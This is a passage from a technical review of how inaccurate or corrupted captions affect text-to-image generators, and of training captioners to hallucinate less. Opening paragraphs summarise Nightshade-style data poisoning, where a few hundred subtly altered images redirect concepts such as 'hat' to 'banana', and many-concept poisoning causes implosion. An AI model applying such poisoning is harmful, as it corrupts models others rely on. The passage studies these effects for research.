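They also continued training three existing generators on 100,000 new pairs. Adding 750 mismatched pairs corrupted a concept about 85% of the time, although the generators had previously seen an average of 986,000 correct examples of each. If concepts were as common in the new data as in a pre-training set of 600 million images, only about 160 of the new pairs would have shown the concept correctly, and more than four-fifths of the recent examples would have been wrong. Recent examples can outweigh older ones, so the result may not mean that a tiny error rate is enough to corrupt a concept.

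The full Nightshade method uses subtly altered images that look correct to people but resemble something else to the generator's image encoder. With 200 such images in the training data, Stable Diffusion 2's attention map for "hat" shifted from the hat's shape to a banana, and its map for "handbag" shifted to a fork. This is direct evidence that training data can redirect a word's attention, but it comes from deliberately altered images, not ordinary false captions.

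Ding, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, studied the effect of poisoning many concepts at once. Poisoning one concept taught the generator to link a word to the wrong visual content, but poisoning many distorted links across the vocabulary, until the generator produced incoherent images even for unpoisoned words. Plainly mismatched image-caption pairs needed fewer poisoned concepts than subtly altered images to do the same damage.

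Caption hallucinations also affect many words at once, but a poisoned pair is a much stronger signal. Shan and colleagues kept the captions from naming what the picture showed, so no correct word competed with the false one. They also gave each word a single wrong meaning. Typical hallucinated captions are mostly accurate, and their false words vary from image to image. The poisoning results therefore show that mismatched pairs can change a word's meaning, but their thresholds don't apply to recaptioned datasets.

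Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the same generator on the same images with different sets of ordinary model-written captions, then compared the resulting noise predictions. The difference between the predictions grew at first and then levelled off, so further training did not remove the influence of the captions. However, the captions differed in length and style as well as accuracy, and any of these could have kept the predictions different.

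The researchers also tested how well a simple classifier could recognise objects from the generators' internal features. The classifier was right 82.2% of the time for the generator trained on the original web text, 85.0% for LLaVA's captions and 89.5% for Share-Captioner's. They take this as a sign that even minor hallucinations affect the features. But Share-Captioner had both the highest hallucination rate of the three and the best result, so the extra detail in its captions may have mattered more than their errors.

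### Which errors should matter most

Random mistakes about common objects should do the least harm, since correct examples outnumber them and guidance can restore much of what they weaken. They may still cause more missing objects at low guidance strength, or less variety if a developer raises the strength to compensate. Systematic errors should be more harmful, because the generator can learn the pattern and guidance then amplifies it. This is a deduction, since Varma and colleagues observed such patterns in captions, not in the output of a generator trained on them.

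Rare words are vulnerable because false mentions can outnumber true ones even when the false-mention rate is low. Suppose a captioner mentions an object in 90% of the images that show it and 0.1% of those that don't. If the object appears in 5% of images, only 2% of the captions that mention it are false. If it appears in 0.04% of images, 74% are false. Real captioners may invent rare objects less often than common ones, which would narrow the gap.

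In the ideal formula, guidance could overcome even the 74% error rate if the mistakes were random. But this relies on exact estimates of how the word changes the image, which are hard to learn from few examples. Shan and colleagues' tests of 15 objects support the concern about rare words, since rarer concepts were easier to corrupt. The number of their optimised images needed to corrupt a concept also rose in proportion to the number of correct examples, as expected if the share of wrong pairs matters more than their total. They found that over 92% of nouns in the LAION-Aesthetic dataset each appeared in the captions of fewer than 0.04% of images.

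Names that distinguish similar things, such as species, car models or building styles, combine several of these problems. The names are often rare, the captioner tends to apply them to lookalikes, and a wrong name usually replaces the right one instead of appearing beside it. DALL-E 3's trouble with plant and bird species fits this account. A developer could test it by measuring, for each name, how much more often the captioner uses it for the right thing than for its closest lookalikes. That ratio, which an overall hallucination rate doesn't show, determines what guidance can recover.

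## Experiments that train generators on inaccurate captions

Researchers can test how false captions affect a generator by training several copies on the same images and changing only the text. Some researchers deliberately add errors to accurate captions, so they know roughly how much of the text is wrong. Others compare captions from different captioning models. These contain errors that captioners actually make, but they also differ in length, style and detail.

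### Corrupting captions in measured steps

Cheng and colleagues took the first approach. They used 8,012 images for which people had described the whole scene and many separate regions. A language model, Llama 2 70B, shortened each description to at most 77 tokens. It also wrote a corrupted version by editing the content, changing the sentence structure or reshuffling the words.

The researchers then varied the share of correct sentences (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%) and the number of region descriptions added to the main caption (zero to three). Captions averaged 12 nouns and 55 tokens without added descriptions, and 35 nouns and 158 tokens with three.

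For each of the 20 mixes, the researchers fine-tuned PixArt-α, an open generator that can read up to 512 tokens. They tested each fine-tuned model on T2I-CompBench, which checks whether generated images show objects with the right colours, shapes, textures, positions and interactions. The table gives the average over these five categories.

| Correct sentences | No added regions | One | Two | Three |
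|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2377 | 0.2701 | 0.2814 | 0.3000 |
| 25% | 0.2565 | 0.2834 | 0.2927 | 0.3138 |
| 50% | 0.2826 | 0.3137 | 0.3167 | 0.3237 |
| 75% | 0.2987 | 0.3251 | 0.3281 | 0.3361 |
| 100% | 0.3196 | 0.3379 | 0.3408 | 0.3471 |

The score rises at every step down or to the right, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. Short captions with no corrupted sentences scored higher (0.3196) than long captions in which every sentence was corrupted (0.3000), although the long ones had nearly three times as many nouns. Cheng and colleagues conclude that precision matters more than recall.

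That conclusion depends on which cells of the table we compare. Long captions with half their sentences corrupted scored 0.3237, slightly better than short, fully correct ones. In HalDec-Bench, 6.5% to 26.6% of real captioners' sentences were false, so most of these captioners belong near the bottom of the table. In the bottom two rows, adding three region descriptions raised the score by 0.028 to 0.037, while correcting the last quarter of the sentences raised it by 0.011 to 0.021. For a developer whose captioner is already fairly accurate, this experiment supports adding detail at least as strongly as removing errors.

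Results also differed by category. The colour score doubled from 0.18 with the worst mix to 0.37 with the best. Training on long corrupted captions gave a higher position score than training on short correct ones (0.173 versus 0.151). The score for interactions between objects changed little, perhaps because it was computed with CLIP, which is poor at detecting a single wrong detail.

Cheng and colleagues explain that most corrupted sentences were largely accurate, with a few wrong elements, so the row label "0% correct" does not mean that every claim was false. Some reshuffled sentences may have been nonsense rather than false, and some restructured ones may still have been true. The share of false claims is therefore unknown.

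The errors also differ from a captioner's own because Llama 2 changed the text without access to the image, so its mistakes would not cluster around blurry shapes or lookalike objects. The training was also brief, at about 2,500 steps of 32 images, and adjusted only a small set of added weights. PixArt-α had already learned most of the words. The results table doesn't include the generator before fine-tuning, so it can't show whether corrupted captions damaged what the generator had already learned or whether it just learned less from them.

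### Three real captioners

In a second test, Cheng and colleagues used errors that captioners make naturally. They had three captioners write concise descriptions of 118,000 COCO photographs, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 and its larger successor SDXL on each set of captions.

| Captioner | Entities per caption | Precision score | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 4.90 | 0.911 | 0.3838 | 0.3652 |
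| BLIP-2 | 2.12 | 0.931 | 0.3770 | 0.3379 |
| uform | 6.52 | 0.831 | 0.3710 | 0.3277 |

The gap between the best and worst captioner was 0.013 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 0.038 for SDXL, compared with 0.109 between the extremes of the artificial test. BLIP-2 beat uform on both generators while naming a third as many entities, which fits the researchers' view that precision matters more. But LLaVA beat BLIP-2 with slightly lower precision and more than twice as many entities. The effects of precision and detail are hard to separate because there were only three captioners, which also differ in vocabulary and style.

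LLaVA-1.5, a relative of one of the captioners, produced the precision scores, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it may have favoured LLaVA's captions. T2I-CompBench also uses one of the captioners, BLIP-2, to check colours, shapes and textures in the generated images. It could therefore favour a generator that had learned to use words for these properties as BLIP-2 does. Any such advantage was probably small, since the generators trained on BLIP-2's captions had the lowest colour scores of the three.

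### One million images with different captions

Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, compared captioners on a larger scale. They selected a million web images with high aesthetic scores and continued training Stable Diffusion 1.1 on them for four passes, always in the same order. One copy of the generator trained on the original web text. Three others each trained on detailed captions from a different captioner: LLaVA-Next with 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-Next with 34 billion, and InternVL2 with 76 billion.

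For testing, the researchers collected over 1,000 short prompts and had GPT-4o write three longer versions of each. They generated ten images per prompt and used PickScore, a model that approximates human preferences, to rate how well each image matched its prompt.

Generators followed prompts better when trained on captions from stronger captioners, and InternVL2's captions gave clearly the best results. On a separate benchmark, GenAI-Bench, the generator trained on InternVL2's captions scored 0.658, compared with 0.602 for the one trained on web text. The LLaVA captions had a more mixed effect. On the shortest prompts, the generators trained on them did worse than before the extra training and worse than the copy trained on web text.

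Brack and colleagues attribute InternVL2's advantage to fewer hallucinations and more accurate descriptions. They noticed that the LLaVA models were more likely to get details such as a bird's colours wrong, and they found no false descriptions in a sample of InternVL2's captions. However, they did not count errors systematically for each captioner. The LLaVA models also struggled to write detailed captions of a consistent length, so the captions differed in detail and length as well as accuracy.

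In one of their examples, the web text for a photograph of a bird is "white-bellied-blue-flycatcher-female-2". All three captioners describe the bird's colours, but none names the species. A generator trained on these captions may follow most prompts better but lose an accurate example of a rare name, and an average score can miss that loss.

The researchers also tested whether the resolution of the images given to the captioner affects the generator. Generators trained on captions written from 512-pixel images did slightly better than those trained on captions written from 128-pixel versions, but the differences were within the confidence intervals. Low resolution may still cause errors about small objects, but any errors had little effect on these averages.

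### The cost of detailed captions

Training on detailed captions also had disadvantages. An automatic classifier rated images from the generator trained on web text as the most attractive, even though web text was the noisiest source of captions. The generator trained on InternVL2's captions often produced plain grey backgrounds for short prompts, and its images for the same prompt varied less.

Brack and colleagues suggest that a small generator has to divide its capacity between appearance and prompt following. When captions explain little about the images, the generator can reduce its training error mainly by learning what the images look like. Learning what the words mean reduces the error more when captions are detailed.

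When the researchers prompted InternVL2 to write very short captions, the generator trained on them matched the web-text version on aesthetics and followed prompts better. The shortness of web text therefore seems a likelier explanation for the web-text version's aesthetic results than its inaccuracy.

Captions of random length gave the best compromise, with the highest PickScore results overall, a smaller aesthetic gap and less loss of variety. Showing a new caption on every pass through the data brought no clear advantage. Having InternVL2 write as a biologist, a poet or one of 18 other characters made prompt following considerably worse, so captions can harm a generator through their style as well as their errors.

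### How often captions use a word

Brack and colleagues also studied the generators' output when a prompt didn't specify a person's gender. They generated 100 images for each of 150 occupations and used a face classifier to estimate the share of people who looked male.

| Training captions | Male share of gendered terms in captions | Male share of people in generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 41% | 62% |
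| Detailed captions | 68% | 70% |
| Random-length captions | 67% | 70% |

The figure was 52% for the generator before the extra training and 68% for the training images themselves. All the copies trained on the same images, so the eight-point difference between web text and the new captions must come from the text or from chance variation between training runs.

Word frequency alone doesn't predict the result, though. The generator trained on web text moved towards the training images and away from its captions. For "psychologist", fewer than 30% of the people in the training images and captions were male, compared with about 80% in the generated images. Brack and colleagues think this happened because the occupation was rare in the training data. A captioner that habitually guesses gender could plausibly shift a generator's output, but these figures give no simple rule for how far.

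### Why slight corruption can help

In *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained more than 50 generators with 0% to 20% of the labels or captions corrupted. Corruption of up to about 7.5% improved nearly every measure of the generated images, which seems to conflict with the work on precision. At higher levels, most measures worsened, though some stayed better than with clean data.

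In the main experiments, the researchers trained generators from scratch on two datasets. In ImageNet-1K, which has a class label for each image, they changed some labels to random other classes. In CC3M, which has web captions, they swapped the captions of randomly chosen pairs of images. They tested the CC3M generators with prompts from COCO. In further experiments, they changed labels only within a smaller group of classes, or had GPT-4 rewrite captions with varying amounts of false content. Slight corruption helped in these cases too.

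To explain the benefit, Chen and colleagues analysed a much simpler generator. Each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points with true mean $\mu$ and variance 1 in every direction. Instead of changing labels, they add random noise of strength $\gamma$ to the vector that represents the label. If the training examples have sample mean $\hat{\mu}$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the generator's output changes from

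$$\mathcal{N}(\hat{\mu},\,\Sigma)\quad\text{to}\quad \mathcal{N}\!\left(\frac{\hat{\mu}}{1+\gamma^2},\;\Sigma+\frac{\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}\lVert\hat{\mu}\rVert^2 I\right)$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is a normal distribution with the given mean and covariance, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The noise spreads the output out and pulls its mean slightly towards zero.

Some extra spread is useful because a finite sample tends to be too narrow. With $n$ examples, the sample variance averages $(n-1)/n$, or 0.99 for 100 examples. If $\lVert\hat{\mu}\rVert$ is 1, noise with $\gamma$ of about 0.1 corrects for this. With a million examples, the right $\gamma$ is about 0.001. More noise makes the output too broad. In this model, the benefit comes from correcting for a small sample, so it shrinks as the number of examples grows.

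Other results in the paper also suggest that the benefit doesn't come from the false information itself. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID) of ImageNet generators. FID compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

| Change to training | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 9.44 |
| Dropout, a standard way to limit overfitting | 8.67 |
| Label smoothing, another standard method | 8.49 |
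| Fixed set of wrong labels | 8.44 |
| New wrong labels chosen during training | 8.13 |
| Random noise added to every label's vector | 7.00 |

Two ordinary methods achieved almost the same improvement as a fixed set of wrong labels, and adding noise to the vectors did much better. Developers can therefore get this benefit without putting false statements in the captions. The generators had also seen each ImageNet image about 70 times, so overfitting is a concern.

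### Random corruption and systematic errors

The two sets of results may be compatible, even though their conclusions differ. Chen and colleagues corrupted at most 20% of the labels or captions, while the smallest amount of corruption Cheng and colleagues tested was 25% of sentences. A small improvement at 5% corruption, followed by a decline, would be consistent with both.

The harm also depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. If 7.5% of ImageNet labels change at random to one of the 999 other classes, about 7.5% of the images labelled "teapot" show something else. But each wrong class supplies less than 0.01% of the images with that label, and guidance can largely correct random errors like these. A captioner's systematic errors could do harm at the same error rate, because guidance may amplify them.

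The label changes within a smaller group of classes don't test this, because the new label was still chosen at random from that group. GPT-4's rewritten captions come closer to real hallucinations, since language models tend to add plausible details. But GPT-4 was deliberately corrupting text rather than describing a picture, so its errors wouldn't reproduce a captioner's visual mistakes.

The measurements could also miss a false association. FID does not measure whether an image matches its prompt. Inception score, another main measure, is higher when a classifier confidently recognises the images, even if the prompt requested something else. The researchers also measured CLIP score for the generators trained on captions, and it improved, but a few corrupted words would barely change an average over many COCO prompts.

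*Robust Learning of Diffusion Models with Extremely Noisy Conditions* (Chen, Dobbie and colleagues, 2025) reports that very noisy labels make generation significantly worse, and that existing methods for coping with label noise fail at high noise levels.

### Tests on newer generators

*Moving Alphabet* (2026), the closest follow-up to the work on precision and recall, trained text-to-video models on a dataset that allowed separate control of caption precision and recall. Low precision did more damage than low recall. With recall intact, the models drew the right colour 95% of the time when caption precision was 1, 21% when it was 0.5 and 8% when it was 0.3.

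The drop to 21% is surprisingly large, because an ideal generator would draw the right colour at least half the time if half the colour words were still right. The models apparently missed much of what they could have learned from the correct captions. This supports the concern about attributes, but a precision of 0.5 is far below that of current captioners, and the result may not apply to web photographs.

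Zeng and colleagues compared five captioners using a more modern generator, and their results support Brack and colleagues' finding for still images. The captioners were all Qwen models, ranging from Qwen2-VL 2B to Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. Stronger captioners can also describe more, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference between them came from accuracy.

Another experiment by Zeng and colleagues shows that caption length can easily distort such comparisons. They trained generators on short and long captions from the same captioner and tested them on GenEval, a benchmark with short prompts about objects and their attributes.

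| Training captions | Original short prompts | Prompts repeated 12 times | Prompts expanded by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All short | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| All long | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

The generator trained on long captions scored very poorly on the original prompts. Repeating each prompt 12 times nearly tripled its score, even though repetition adds no information. When a language model expanded the prompts, this generator did better than the other one. A captioner that writes longer text could therefore appear harmful only because the test prompts are short.

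Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend training only on long captions and expanding users' prompts, while Brack and colleagues recommend captions of random length. Their recommendations may differ partly because Brack and colleagues used an older generator that accepts at most 77 tokens, and they did not rely on expanding short prompts.

Aubin and colleagues found that the choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. They trained one generator on ImageNet captions from each of four captioners and a fifth on a mixture of all four. The mixture had the worst FID, at 8.0, compared with 5.2 for the verbose captioner ShareGPT4V, but its images matched varied prompts better, as measured by LongCLIP. The researchers chose a mixture for their dataset. They did not vary accuracy separately, so the experiment can't show whether mixing dilutes each captioner's characteristic errors or only exposes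 the generator to more styles. Fine-tuning comparisons by Zhang and colleagues at Tencent and by Yu and colleagues also change more than the error rate.

### The comparison still missing

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a captioner's own false statements. Those that corrupt a known amount of text use artificial errors, and those that use natural errors also change other properties of the captions. They also don't compare random and systematic errors at the same rate, or trace a particular hallucinated word from the training captions to the images the generator makes for it.

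In a direct test, people or reliable tools could first check every claim in one captioner's descriptions of a large image collection. One generator would then train on the captions as written, and a second on captions with the false claims corrected but the length and style unchanged. A third would train on captions in which the false claims had been moved from their original images to randomly chosen ones, where they were also false. Comparing the first two would show how much the captioner's errors harm the generator. Comparing the first and third would show whether the pattern of errors matters as well as their number.

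An ordinary benchmark average might not be sensitive enough to detect the effect of correcting a small share of sentences. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, correcting the last 25% of sentences raised the average score by 0.011 to 0.021. If the effect is proportional, correcting 5% would raise it by only 0.002 to 0.004.

General benchmarks may also depend little on rare words. Brack and colleagues reduced the number of different images while keeping the amount of training constant, and prompt following declined only when fewer than about 5,000 images remained. A set that small can contain few examples of any rare species or car model. To detect false associations, researchers would need to prompt the generator with the affected words and check whether the images show the right thing or whatever the captioner had confused with it.

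## Training captioners to hallucinate less

Developers can reduce caption hallucinations by training the captioner further. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only good captions, so it gives the captioner no direct signal about what to avoid. Preference training adds that signal by using pairs of captions for the same image, one of which has fewer hallucinations.

A captioner can also lower its hallucination rate by writing less. A caption like "An outdoor scene with animals" is rarely false, but a generator learns almost nothing from it. A lower rate is an improvement only if the captions still cover about as much of the image.

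### Direct preference optimization

A widely used form of preference training is direct preference optimization, or DPO. Zhang and colleagues at Tencent, who used it to build the captioner behind Hunyuan-Recap100M, give a loss that can be written as

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\sigma\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad s(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the image with its instruction, $y_w$ is the better caption, $y_l$ is the worse one, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all pairs. The score $s(y)$ rises when training makes caption $y$ more likely. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the captioner being trained assigns to a whole caption. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the captioner from before this training. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and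 1, and $\beta$ sets how much weight changes from the reference model get.

At the start, the fraction is 1 for both captions and the loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of the better caption and halves that of the worse one. With $\beta=0.1$, the difference inside the brackets is $0.1\times\ln 4=0.139$, and the loss falls to 0.626. Pairs that the captioner already separates well have less influence on further training. The weight of each pair is

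$$\sigma\big(s(y_l)-s(y_w)\big)$$

which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the gap grows.

DPO compares whole captions. If the worse caption is "Two dogs sleep beside a bench with a lantern" and only the lantern is false, training still lowers the probability of the entire sentence. Raising the probability of a better caption that also mentions the dogs and the bench largely cancels this effect for those words. But if the better caption is just shorter and omits the bench, the captioner also learns to leave out the bench.

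### Tencent's pipeline

Zhang and colleagues took image-text pairs from five public datasets and used GPT-4o to draft detailed captions, of which 43,408 remained after human review. They then fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on these captions for ten passes.

For DPO, the fine-tuned captioner wrote eight captions for each of 300,000 images. An internal critic, made of two 72-billion-parameter models, split the captions into details and checked each one against the image. The best and worst of the eight captions formed a pair. Longer captions are more likely to contain an error, so this pairing could have favored shorter ones. The team therefore selected 218,000 pairs in which the preferred and rejected captions had similar lengths overall.

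More DPO data helped at first, but the gains then levelled off. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the fixed reference model, whose training signal hardly changes as the dataset grows. For what they call continuous DPO, they made the improved captioner the new reference model and had it caption another 200,000 images. The critic chose new pairs, and 139,000 remained after length balancing. Replacing the reference model resets both fractions to 1, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.5 again. The new pairs also contain mistakes the captioner still makes, rather than ones it has already unlearned. The experiment changed the reference model and the pairs together, so it can't show which change mattered.

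The team measured progress on images from Wukong, a Chinese web dataset.

| Stage | Training examples | Clean captions | At most two false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2-VL-7B | – | 48.3% | 87.9% |
| Fine-tuning on reviewed captions | 43,408 | shown only in a chart | shown only in a chart |
| DPO | 218,000 pairs | about 74.5% | about 97.6% |
| Continuous DPO | 139,000 pairs | 77.9% | about 98.1% |

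The DPO row is inferred. Zhang and colleagues credit DPO with a gain of 29.53 points in clean captions and continuous DPO, the second round, with another 3.4. But 48.33 plus 29.53 already gives the final 77.9%, so the 29.53 points presumably cover the whole pipeline. If so, the second round contributed little compared with the earlier steps.

### What the generator results show

The team also fine-tuned Hunyuan-DiT, Tencent's open generator, on 2 million images with the new captions. They report that its FID fell by 17.1 on an internal test set and 13.3 on COCO. To compute FID, a program passes real and generated images through a recognition network, which turns each image into a vector. It then compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the real ($r$) and generated ($g$) vectors:

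$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The prompts don't appear in the formula. If a generator drew a lute for every "abacus" prompt and an abacus for every "lute" prompt, and the test had equally many of each, its FID could be the same as that of a generator that drew both correctly. A lower FID is therefore not direct evidence of fewer false associations.

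Most of the reported drop also came before any training.

| Test images | Original captions as prompts | New captions as prompts | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent's internal set | 62.4 | 49.1 | 45.3 |
| COCO | 28.8 | 21.1 | 15.5 |

Longer prompts, with the generator unchanged, account for 78% of the drop on Tencent's images and 58% on COCO. In one example, the original prompt is "Jellyfish", while the new caption describes two orange or light red jellyfish against a black background. A generator given the new caption is much more likely to match the test photograph.

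Fine-tuning accounts for the remaining 3.8 and 5.6 points, but the researchers did not fine-tune another copy on less accurate captions of the same images, so longer captions or additional training could explain the gain, rather than caption accuracy. CLIP score, which does compare images with text, also rose after fine-tuning, from 0.344 to 0.357 on the internal set and from 0.305 to 0.313 on COCO. The paper's sample images are more relevant to caption accuracy because the generator drew an abacus and a yueqin (a Chinese lute) more accurately after fine-tuning, but they are only a few chosen examples.

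Zhang and colleagues trained one vision-language model on 20 million captions by the original Qwen2-VL-7B and another on 20 million by the improved captioner. When the models wrote captions themselves, 65.1% of the first model's captions were clean, compared with 73.9% of the second's. This suggests that models can learn to hallucinate from their training captions, but it doesn't show that an image generator would be affected in the same way.

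### Captions that stay long but name fewer objects

Length balancing doesn't necessarily prevent captions from becoming vaguer. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) compared LLaVA-1.5 with four publicly available versions that other researchers had trained on preferences, using each model's descriptions of the same 500 COCO photographs.

| Captioner | Object mentions that are false | Real objects covered | Words per caption | Kinds of object per caption |
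|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 14.4% | 80.5% | 90 | 3.2 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 93 | 2.2 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 78 | 2.1 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 75 | 2.2 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 84 | 2.8 |

RLAIF-V wrote slightly longer captions than the original model but named a third fewer kinds of object.

Lee then measured how much of the improvement LLaVA-1.5 could achieve by stopping earlier. At every step, Lee added a constant to the model's score for ending the caption, and adjusted the constant until the captions covered as many real objects as RLAIF-V's. This reduced the false share from 14.4% to about 7.6%. RLAIF-V's was 3.4%, so stopping earlier reproduced 61% of its improvement. Across two sets of photographs, it reproduced 58% to 86% of the improvement for RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR. When Lee matched the number of words instead of coverage, it reproduced at most 22%,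 so a comparison at equal length would have missed most of the effect.

Making these three models write more didn't restore the omitted objects, as 94% to 96% of the added object mentions repeated something already in the caption. LLaVA-1.5 named nearly half of the objects that the three models missed, so many of them were recognisable to a model with the same architecture. Preference training brought some real improvement, since RLAIF-V kept a 4 to 5 percentage point advantage at equal coverage. These results cover only one older base model and COCO's 80 kinds of object, and they don't cover colours or positions.

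On the available evidence, Tencent's captions do better on coverage. For images from Recap-DataComp-1B, they average 6.64 details, compared with 6.95 in that dataset's own captions. They are also 47% longer, so they contain about a third fewer details for the same amount of text. But Zhang and colleagues do not report how many details Qwen2-VL-7B gave before training, so it is unclear how much their pipeline reduced coverage.

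DPO's gain in accuracy can outweigh its loss of coverage. In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied DPO to the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They measured accuracy as the share of named objects that are real and coverage as the share of real objects named, then took the harmonic mean of the two. This score rose from 73.2 to 74.8 on COCO, and from 64.2 to 70.0 when they checked a longer list of objects. However, the model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about another set of images fell from 83.9% to 71.8%.

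### Rewarding individual claims

Reinforcement learning gives more control over what counts as a good caption. The captioner writes several captions for an image, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If each caption gets only one score, a single false detail can lower the probability of everything else in it. When Long and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with one score per caption using GRPO, a standard method, the number of separate facts per detailed description fell from 41.6 to 31.7.

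Scoring each part of a sentence separately gave a better result. Parts that named an absent object received a penalty, parts that named a new real object received a reward, and parts that named no objects received a small penalty for being uninformative. Coverage rose from 64.3% to 73.7%, while the share of false object mentions fell from 15.1% to 13.4%. The method required labels for the presence or absence of 160 kinds of object in 5,000 images, and its rewards do not cover colour, text or position.

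*ClaimDiff-RL* describes a reward that covers all kinds of visual claim. Its developers first fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-32B on captions written by Gemini-3-Pro. During reinforcement learning, the captioner wrote eight captions for each of 10,000 images. Gemini-3-Pro listed the differences between each caption and a reference caption it had also written. It then checked each difference against the image to decide whether one caption, both or neither was right, so the reference was not assumed to be correct.

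The judge also rates the severity of each error. By default, an error of style or tone has a weight of 1, an omission 1.25 and a false claim 1.6. If the judge lists $D$ differences, $E_A$ is the weighted total of the captioner's errors, $E_B$ is the reference caption's total and $W_{\max}$ is the largest weight, the two versions of the reward are

$$R_{\text{rel}}=\frac12-\frac12\,\text{clamp}\!\left(\frac{E_A-E_B}{W_{\max}D},-1,1\right),\qquad R_{\text{actor}}=1-\frac{E_A}{W_{\max}D}$$

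where "clamp" keeps the value between −1 and 1. The relative version, $R_{\text{rel}}$, rewards the captioner for doing better than the reference caption, so it gains by including a detail that the reference missed. The second version, $R_{\text{actor}}$, counts only the captioner's own errors. If the judge finds no differences, the caption receives a neutral score, because a perfect score would reward captions too vague to disagree with anything.

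The weights determine when guessing is better than leaving a detail out. Suppose the reference caption correctly mentions a detail that the captioner is unsure about. The penalty for leaving it out is 1.25. The penalty for a guess is 1.6 if it is wrong and zero if it is right, so guessing has a lower average penalty whenever its chance of being right exceeds $1-1.25/1.6$, or 22%. The table gives this threshold for three sets of weights, with the errors that the developers measured on 160 images after training with the relative reward.

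| Weights for style, omission, false claim | Guessing pays above | False claims per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0% | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 22% | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 25% | 1.32 | 0.92 |

With equal weights, training gives the captioner no incentive to omit claims, and it makes the most false ones. Heavier penalties for false claims reduce them by 0.86 per caption but increase missing facts by 0.43. Developers can choose the balance between the two errors, but the method doesn't remove the trade-off.

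The developers also penalized vague wording. The judge treats "red or orange" as an error if the image clearly shows red. A separate rule multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each hedge beyond roughly one per 90 words. Without this rule, the captioner used hedging phrases about twice as often.

For comparison, the developers trained other copies with a single score from 0 to 10 for the whole caption. These copies made fewer false claims, but their captions were shorter and left out more. When the judge had no reference caption, the object-counting score on a public captioning benchmark fell from 44.1 to 31.1. The relative reward raised the object-counting score to 49.8 and the benchmark average from 69.5 to 71.5. The version that counted only the captioner's errors reduced hallucinations more and left the average almost unchanged, at 69.3.

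The main weakness is the dependence on Gemini-3-Pro, which wrote the fine-tuning captions and the reference captions for training, judged the training, and counted the errors on the 160 test images. People who audited about 300 of its test labels agreed with 87% of them. But during training, the judge looks for differences between the captioner's caption and the reference, so it usually doesn't check a false claim that appears in both. The captioner is likely to repeat some of Gemini-3-Pro's mistakes because it learned from that model's captions. The test images have human-written reference captions, and when the developers removed these, the same judge found about a third fewer false claims in the same captions.

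*CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards captions for being useful. A language model answers questions about the image from the caption alone, and the captioner gets a higher reward when the answers are right. This discourages vague captions, but a false detail isn't penalized unless it affects one of the answers.

### Steering a captioner with its own exaggerated errors

Some methods use an image generator to find errors in captions. According to *Re$^3$Cap* (2026), several groups have rewarded captioners when an image generated from the caption resembles the original. *Exposing Hallucinations To Suppress Them* (Shi, Yang and Liu, 2025) uses generated images without training the captioner.

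In their example, LLaVA-1.5 describes a photograph of an aeroplane over water and adds several birds that aren't there. The researchers give this caption to the generator FLUX.1-dev, which draws the birds clearly. The captioner's image encoder then turns both pictures into vectors, and the captioner describes the original photograph again. This time, the program changes its internal representation of the image in an early layer:

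$$K'=K+\alpha f(I)-\beta f(I')$$

where $K$ is the representation at an image position, $f(I)$ the encoded photograph and $f(I')$ the encoded drawing. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, so the change is a tenth of the difference between the two encodings. It moves the captioner towards the photograph and away from whatever the drawing added, including the birds. It also moves the captioner away from anything FLUX.1-dev added on its own, since the formula can't distinguish the generator's inventions from the captioner's.

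The second caption no longer mentions birds, but some of the replacement text is vague. It calls the water "a lake or a large body of water" and ends with a remark about freedom and adventure.

| Captioner | Captions with an absent object | Real objects covered | Caption length |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 53.0% → 47.8% | 81.0% → 80.1% | 92 → 92 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 22.4% → 6.6% | 64.4% → 60.2% | 168 → 120 |
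| Cambrian-8B | 9.6% → 8.0% | 53.4% → 53.3% | 65 → 67 |
| InstructBLIP | 57.4% → 56.4% | 74.7% → 75.2% | 98 → 99 |

LLaVA-1.5 improved modestly and lost little object coverage. LLaVA-NeXT improved most, but its captions became 29% shorter and covered fewer objects, so Shi and colleagues' claim that the gains did not reduce length or informativeness doesn't hold for this model. Some of its improvement probably came from writing less, and Lee's early-stopping test would show how much.

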